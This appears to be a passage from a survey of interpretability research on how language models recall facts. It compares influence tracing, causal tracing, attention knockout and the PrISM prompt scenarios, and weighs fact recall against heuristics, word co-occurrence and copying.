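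Saturation is one reason for the weaker results on real facts. Once a model predicts an answer well, the gradient for that answer is close to zero and carries little information about where the model learned it. Word overlap also gives BM25 a large advantage on real sentences, though it doesn't make BM25 reliable. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), BM25 retrieved a sentence about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units when the question was about a website network with more than 100 million monthly visitors. BM25's accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text.

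This way of scoring assumes that a model learns a fact from sentences that state it. That is reasonable for facts a model has just learned from a known set of sentences. But if a model's answer came from other passages, a method that found them would get a low score.

### Passages that raise an answer without stating the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether a passage states a fact and whether it changes the model's answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested 5,415 facts. To measure a passage's effect on the answer, they gave the finished model one more training step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

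The table compares two search methods, BM25 and Gecko, with the researchers' gradient method, TrackStar. The first score is the average reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact. The second is the average change in probability from the top ten passages.

| Passages chosen by | T-REx: states the fact | T-REx: change in probability | C4: states the fact | C4: change in probability |
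|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| T-REx's own labels | – | +0.52% | – | – |

The search methods were better at finding statements of the fact, but the passages from TrackStar raised the answer's probability two to four times as much as theirs did. Even sentences that T-REx labels as stating the fact had a smaller effect than the passages from TrackStar.

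Among facts whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or object's name. For the correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different person called Alemayehu. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Both passages seem to support the kind of guess from names and regions that scores well in the Persian study because its wrong answers are random.

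Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers on 1,592 questions. Only 7.1% of the top passages supported the wrong answer, and many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais is an actor, while the dataset lists him as a comedian. Most of the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was often guessing from incomplete information.

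The extra training step shows what would change the answer now, which may differ from what originally taught it to the model. If the model has already learned a fact, another passage stating it may have little effect. A passage that repeats "English" many times could still raise the probability of "English" for any question about languages. TrackStar also has an advantage on this measure because it picks passages by their gradients in the finished model, the same model that then receives the extra training.

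A simple control would measure how much each passage raises the probability of the same answer for a different subject. If the Amsterdam passage raised the probability of "Dutch" as much for a poet from Spain, it would be strengthening a general preference for that answer. The passage would be closer to evidence about the Dutch poet if it had this effect only for him.

As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. That is plausible, but the largest of these models is small by current standards, and a change in the passages TrackStar retrieves is only indirect evidence of a change in how models learn.

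Later work still finds a gap between influence and factual support. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which Ruis and colleagues found passages supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

### Checking influence scores by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used their deletion experiment to check three gradient methods, including TrackStar. They kept only facts that the full model had learned and the model trained on filtered text had not. For these facts, they had direct evidence that the deleted sentences mattered as a group. They then mixed each fact's deleted sentences with 5 million other sentences from the training text and looked at which sentences the methods ranked highest.

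For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences named only the subject or only the object, and 19% named both, which is far above chance. If 100 training sentences named both, a random pick would be one of them about once in 50,000 tries. So the methods detect relevant text, although most of the sentences they ranked highest could not contain the whole fact.

Some of these choices probably reflect the methods more than the model. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short sentence. But Chang and colleagues found that without that step, long irrelevant passages dominate the top results.

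The researchers also subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer, such as "Paris is in Germany", from its influence on the right one, "Paris is in France". This should remove sentences that make both answers more likely. But any sentence that makes "France" more likely will still score well, even if it doesn't mention Paris. With this correction, at most 26% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences named both the subject and the object.

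The two experiments can give different results without either being wrong. A model may learn a common fact from hundreds of sentences that each contribute a little. Removing one of them would change almost nothing, so none would need to rank in the top ten, but removing them all could still leave the model unable to answer correctly.

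## Intervening on the network's internal activations

Researchers can also alter a trained model's internal activations and record the effect on its answer. This examines how the network works, whereas deleting or tracing training text connects an answer to its sources. These experiments distinguish fairly well between answers that draw on something stored about the subject and answers that come from the wording of the prompt. They are much worse at distinguishing fact recall from subject-object co-occurrence, because both begin with what the model has stored about the subject.

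A model such as GPT-2 represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. An attention layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer updates each token's vector using only that vector. The model's answer comes from the final vector of the last token, so information about the subject has to reach that position to affect the answer.

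### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which of these vectors matter for a factual answer. They run the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", and the researchers save the vector of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
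3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The remaining layers then run as usual.

They compare the probability of the correct answer across the runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.301 (an invented figure), that vector's indirect effect would be 0.300, about a third of the total.

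Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the final layers also helped, as expected, since the model's answer comes from that position.

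The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early vector while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. The early vector then had little effect, so it seems to help mainly by giving the MLP layers the right input. Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLP layers receive the subject's name and produce what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

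The noise affects only the subject, so causal tracing follows information about the subject through the network. It doesn't test whether the model uses the relation. A model that ignored "is in downtown" and named the city it most associates with the Space Needle could produce the same results.

Meng and colleagues also tested their proposal by editing the model. They changed the parameters of one middle MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris, and the edit carried over to other wordings. Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the original fact. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J at different layers and compared each edit's success with the causal tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked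 well even at layers where tracing found little information about the fact.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a fact's information passes during processing, while editing shows where a change can override it. Their result doesn't contradict the tracing findings, but it means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. This caution doesn't apply in the same way to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who reset layers to undo what those layers had learned.

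### Attention knockout

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the end of the prompt. They used attention knockout, which prevents the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens. The block covers several neighbouring layers at once (nine of the 48 in GPT-2 XL), because information could otherwise get through in the layer before or after. They then measured how much the probability of the answer fell, as a percentage of its original value.

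Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Together with other tests, this led the researchers to a three-stage account of recall:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector of its last token.
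2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention layers use the relation to extract the right answer from the subject's vector.

The evidence for the first stage comes from converting the subject's vector into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

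For the third stage, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer added to the last token. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one layer's addition ranked the model's eventual answer above every other word. In these cases, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layer was not just copying that vector's top-ranked word.

The measure for the first stage doesn't distinguish facts from loose associations. It counts a word as an attribute of the subject if the word appears in text about the subject, which is a form of co-occurrence. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Whether the model recalls a fact depends on how it selects from this list, in particular on whether the relation helps it choose between two words of the same type.

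Both studies used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and treated the correct answers as recalled facts. If many of these answers came from heuristics instead, the reported pattern would be an average over several processes.

### Sorting prompts by the likely source of the answer

Saynova and colleagues tested this assumption with their PrISM datasets. They made a separate dataset for GPT-2 XL and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, since one model may have stored a fact that another has to guess. They sort prompts using three criteria:

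- **Fact completion:** the answer has the right type, such as a place after "was born in".
- **Confidence:** the model gives the answer consistently across wordings.
- **No heuristics:** the model has probably memorised the fact, and filters find no clue in the name or phrase that could explain the answer.

A threshold of 1,000 Wikipedia page views is used to estimate whether a model has memorised a fact. The criteria give four scenarios, illustrated with examples from GPT-2 XL.

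| Scenario | How the researchers choose the prompts | Example and the model's answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of": other | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real subjects with few page views; the answer appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | Invented subjects; confident answers with one type of cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of": Canada | 8,352 |
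| Exact recall | Real subjects with more page views; confident, correct answers with no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | 1,322 |

The dataset excludes many prompts that don't clearly belong to one scenario, so that the examples of each are clean. The 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, because most facts appear in several wordings.

The researchers' filters flagged 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts used in earlier studies of GPT-2 XL. Of these, 335 had prompt bias, 155 had a revealing name and 20 had both. The name filter applied to only 205 prompts and flagged 175 of them, or 85%. (The paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The researchers also removed prompts about obscure subjects, which left about 478 likely cases of exact recall, or 40% of the set.

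Some independent evidence suggests that the prompt-bias filter detects a real effect. Adding noise to the subject tended to lower the answer's probability less when the filter had flagged the prompt (correlation −0.41). In 22 of the 1,209 prompts, the noise made the answer more likely. Some of these were about a person's religion, and the answer was always "Islam". Other prompts almost contain the answer, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice", where few words besides "hockey" would fit.

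### Different patterns for different sources

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. They measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered, rather than the raw indirect effect. Raw effects give more weight to confident answers. For example, recovering half of the loss is a raw effect of 0.40 if the probability had fallen by 0.80, but 0.05 if it had fallen by 0.10.

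The table combines the tracing results for GPT-2 XL with those from attention knockout.

| Scenario | Where restoring MLP outputs helped most | Largest drop from blocking the subject | Largest drop from blocking other words |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Generic text | Last token, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Last token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No clear peak | Close to zero | 20% |
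| Exact recall | Subject's last token, middle layers | 80% | About 15% |

Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found, and the tracing results for both Llama 2 models support this. The knockout results also suggest that Geva and colleagues had averaged over different processes. The 60% drop they reported for the subject lies between the 40% drop for guesswork and the 80% drop for exact recall.

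The researchers then traced a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The peak at the subject's last token appeared again, although two thirds of the prompts did not clearly show it on their own. Averaging can produce this result. For example, if restoring the middle layers recovers 60% of the loss in recall prompts and 10% in the others, a mixture with one third recall prompts will average about 27%, which looks like a clear peak but does not describe any of the groups.

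Saynova and colleagues' result shows that a peak in an average is little evidence of how many of the answers came from recall, though they don't claim it proves that the earlier studies used such a mixture. The result also gives some support to the original account, because the peak was strongest in the prompts most likely to involve stored facts.

The researchers also trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's scenario from its tracing results. It was right 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly classified 91% of the generic text, 72% of the recall prompts and only 55% of the guesses. It labelled another 21% of the recall prompts as heuristics.

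This result is promising, but it may overstate how well the method would work on new facts. The classifier used 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts, 750 for training and 250 for testing. Each fact appears in about seven wordings, so a random split would put nearly every fact in both sets, and the classifier could have learned features of particular facts. Testing it only on facts absent from its training data would rule this out.

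### Famous, obscure and invented subjects

A more basic problem is that the scenarios differ in their subjects as well as in the source of the answer. The recall prompts are about real subjects that many people look up, the guesses are about obscure real subjects, and the heuristic prompts are about invented people and things. The effect of blocking the subject falls in the same order, from 80% for the better-known subjects to 40% for the obscure ones and almost nothing for the invented ones.

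Familiarity with the subject could therefore explain part of the contrast. Middle MLP layers may retrieve information about any well-known person, whichever fact the prompt tests, but little about an invented one. The peak would then show that the model recognises the subject, but not necessarily that its answer comes from a stored fact.

Using invented subjects made sense because a model can't have memorised where a non-existent person was born, so a confident answer has to come from something else. But a fairer comparison would also include real, well-known subjects for whom the model follows a misleading cue. BERT's answer that Daniel Ceccaldi's native language was Italian is an example, though the test would have to use autoregressive models. The peak would be much better evidence of fact recall if it disappeared for such answers.

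The existing data allow a rougher version of this test. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts, 338 have a well-known subject and a flagged heuristic, and 478 have a well-known subject and no flag. Researchers could trace these two groups separately and compare the results. Familiarity would differ less between the groups, although the model might still have recalled many of the flagged facts.

The results for invented people with revealing names are also puzzling. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer only slightly across prompts with name cues, and raised it for prompts with prompt bias. But GPT-2 XL gives Japan as the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", presumably because the name sounds Japanese, so blocking attention to the name should make "Japan" much less likely.

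One possible explanation is that information about the name had moved to other words before the blocked layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that attention knockout can miss such leakage. Another is that the name filter flags too many answers. It checks whether the answer is among the model's top ten guesses for the country or city where the name is common, so a popular answer could pass without depending on the name. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need further analysis. Replacing the Japanese name with a French one in the same prompt would test more directly whether the name mattered.

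The groups also differ in confidence. The main tracing results come from the prompts with the highest answer probabilities in each scenario. When the researchers used the prompts with the lowest probabilities instead, the last token of the prompt became more important. They take this to mean that either their measure of confidence needs improvement or models process high- and low-probability answers differently.

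### What the filters miss

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters are "leaky". GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers in which the filters found no cue, although the subjects were invented and the model could not have recalled facts about them. Some of these answers seem to come from similar names, as when the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. More than half were about capital cities, where the name filter does not apply. The researchers left all of these answers out of the dataset.

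The recall prompts have the same gap, because the researchers don't filter out names of things, as opposed to people, that could reveal the answer. One of their published examples of exact recall is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of Japanese pop music, and its name alone could suggest the answer. Requiring a well-known subject makes the model more likely to have stored the fact, but can't show that the model used that fact to answer.

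A larger omission is that none of the filters tests for subject-object co-occurrence. Another published example of exact recall is "Palermo is the capital of", completed with "Sicily". Palermo and Sicily must often appear together in the training text, so a model could give this answer without using "capital of". This association would also depend on a familiar subject and could produce the same peak in the middle layers. If the associated word happened to be correct, the prediction would meet every requirement for exact recall.

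The seven relations in PrISM make it hard to rule out that exact recall relies on an association with the subject that largely ignores the relation. Six of the seven have a place as the answer, and a person's birthplace, place of death and country of citizenship are often the same or closely related. The knockout results don't settle the question either. Blocking the words other than the subject had a smaller effect on exact recall than on guesses, as one would expect from such an association. But the last token, such as "of" or "in", could still attend to itself and may already have carried some information about the relation.

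A better test would keep the subject and change the relation, as Elazar and colleagues' anti-patterns do. Researchers could choose a person who was born in one city and died in another, write a prompt about each event, and copy the vectors for the relation from one prompt into the other. If the answer changed to the city that matches the copied relation, the model must have used the relation together with information it had stored about the person.

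The study is also limited to autoregressive models and English prompts that begin with the subject. It therefore does not cover BERT, the source of much of the evidence about name cues and prompt bias.

### When separate signals add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that factual answers usually combine several sources, whereas sorting answers into recall and heuristics assumes that each has one main source. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an autoregressive model, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of".

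Their method uses the fact that a model's final scores are approximately a sum of contributions from its parts. This lets them calculate how much each part directly raises or lowers the score of a word. They apply it to attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and divide each head's contribution according to the tokens it came from. They find four kinds of contribution:

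- Subject heads respond mainly to the subject. A head that extracts sports favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads respond mainly to the relation. They favour many countries after "is in the country of", whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads take information from both the subject and the relation.
- MLP layers at the last token also favour many answers of the right type, without singling out the correct one.

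The table shows how such signals can combine, using invented scores.

| Candidate | Score from the subject | Score from the relation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subject alone would produce "Rome", and the relation alone isn't enough to distinguish Italy from Spain, so the right answer depends on both. In the terms of the rival explanations, the subject contributes an association that ignores the relation, and the relation contributes prompt bias, neither of which would count as fact recall.

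This complicates the PrISM scenarios. If a filter replaces "The Colosseum" with "It", "Italy" might still be among the model's top ten answers, and the prompt would be flagged for prompt bias. The flag would be correct, because the rest of the prompt does make "Italy" more likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that the subject had no part in the answer.

However, adding two separate signals can't account for every fact. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in London, while Bob was born in London and died in Paris. If the score for a city is one number for the person plus another for the relation, then changing "was born in" to "died in" shifts the balance between Paris and London by the same amount for everyone. The correct answers require a shift towards London for Ann and towards Paris for Bob, so no purely additive model can get all four right.

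When adding up independent associations with the subject and the relation would give the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly must combine the two in some other way. Chughtai and colleagues find signs of this in Pythia. Information about the subject reaches the relation's tokens, so mixed heads can also favour the correct answer when they attend to those tokens. The attention of some subject heads also depends on the relation. These results suggest that independent associations contribute much of the score, but they don't show that Pythia only adds them up.

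Pairs of people like Ann and Bob would make a useful test of fact recall. A model could complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding a loose association to a preference for countries, but that strategy would fail on at least one of the four questions about Ann and Bob. Chughtai and colleagues instead used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens.

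### Recalled facts and copied words

A model may also copy a word from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares copying with recall, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by ___". The model would answer "Google" if it copied from the false statement and "Apple" if it recalled the fact.

GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, gave the false word in 96% of cases and the correct one in 4%. Pythia-6.9B gave the correct one in about 30%. Ortu and colleagues found that two attention heads in GPT-2 produced most of the opposition to the false word. These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised correct answers to 50%, as did a similar change to three heads in Pythia.

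Later work suggests that this large increase has less to do with facts than it seems. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by ___". If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads seem to suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

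Campregher and colleagues also found that the subject contained the correct answer in 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer in 71% of these prompts and only 23% of the others, where it often gave neither of the two expected answers. Many apparent successes of recall could therefore be copies from the subject's name. Pythia depended less on such names. When the subject didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised Pythia's correct answers from about 30% to 40%.

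Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the original prompts. The dataset was supposed to contain only facts that the model answered correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small got 5,179 of the 10,000 right. The main pattern remained after they removed the facts it got wrong. However, strengthening the two heads made correct answers dominant only in a few subject areas, chiefly those with product names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007".

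Changing the prompt was about as effective as changing the network. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false statement but replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". GPT-2 small's correct answers rose from 5% to 50% without any intervention on its attention. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but much of the original preference for the false word probably came from the prompt repeating the same sentence.

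Like the misprime tests, these experiments use a tempting wrong answer that ordinary prompts lack. They are relevant to ordinary prompts mainly when a name contains the correct answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. The model can then answer correctly by copying, and an accuracy score can't distinguish copying from recall.

### Newer models and other designs

The details of these mechanisms vary between models. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found much less specialisation among its attention heads. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of correct answers only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in this model, or the method may fail to find the right ones.

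*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token, the reverse of the finding for GPT-2 XL. The paper argues that Meng and colleagues' method of isolating MLP layers did not remove enough of attention's influence, so its experiments block the output of each kind of layer directly.

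The subject's last token seems to matter across a range of model designs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran causal tracing on four models, including masked diffusion models. All four showed an early peak in causal effect at the subject's last token, mainly from MLP layers, and a late one at the answer position, mainly from attention. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread the information more widely.

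No study appears to have repeated the PrISM comparison on the largest current models, so it is unclear whether the contrast between its scenarios holds for them. Newer tracing studies still use CounterFact. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts causal tracing to models that send each token through only a few of many MLP units. It measures how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of a false one, which improves on probability alone because a general preference for place names should largely cancel out. But in its example, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the correct answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan", so a model could choose correctly by copying the first word of the prompt.
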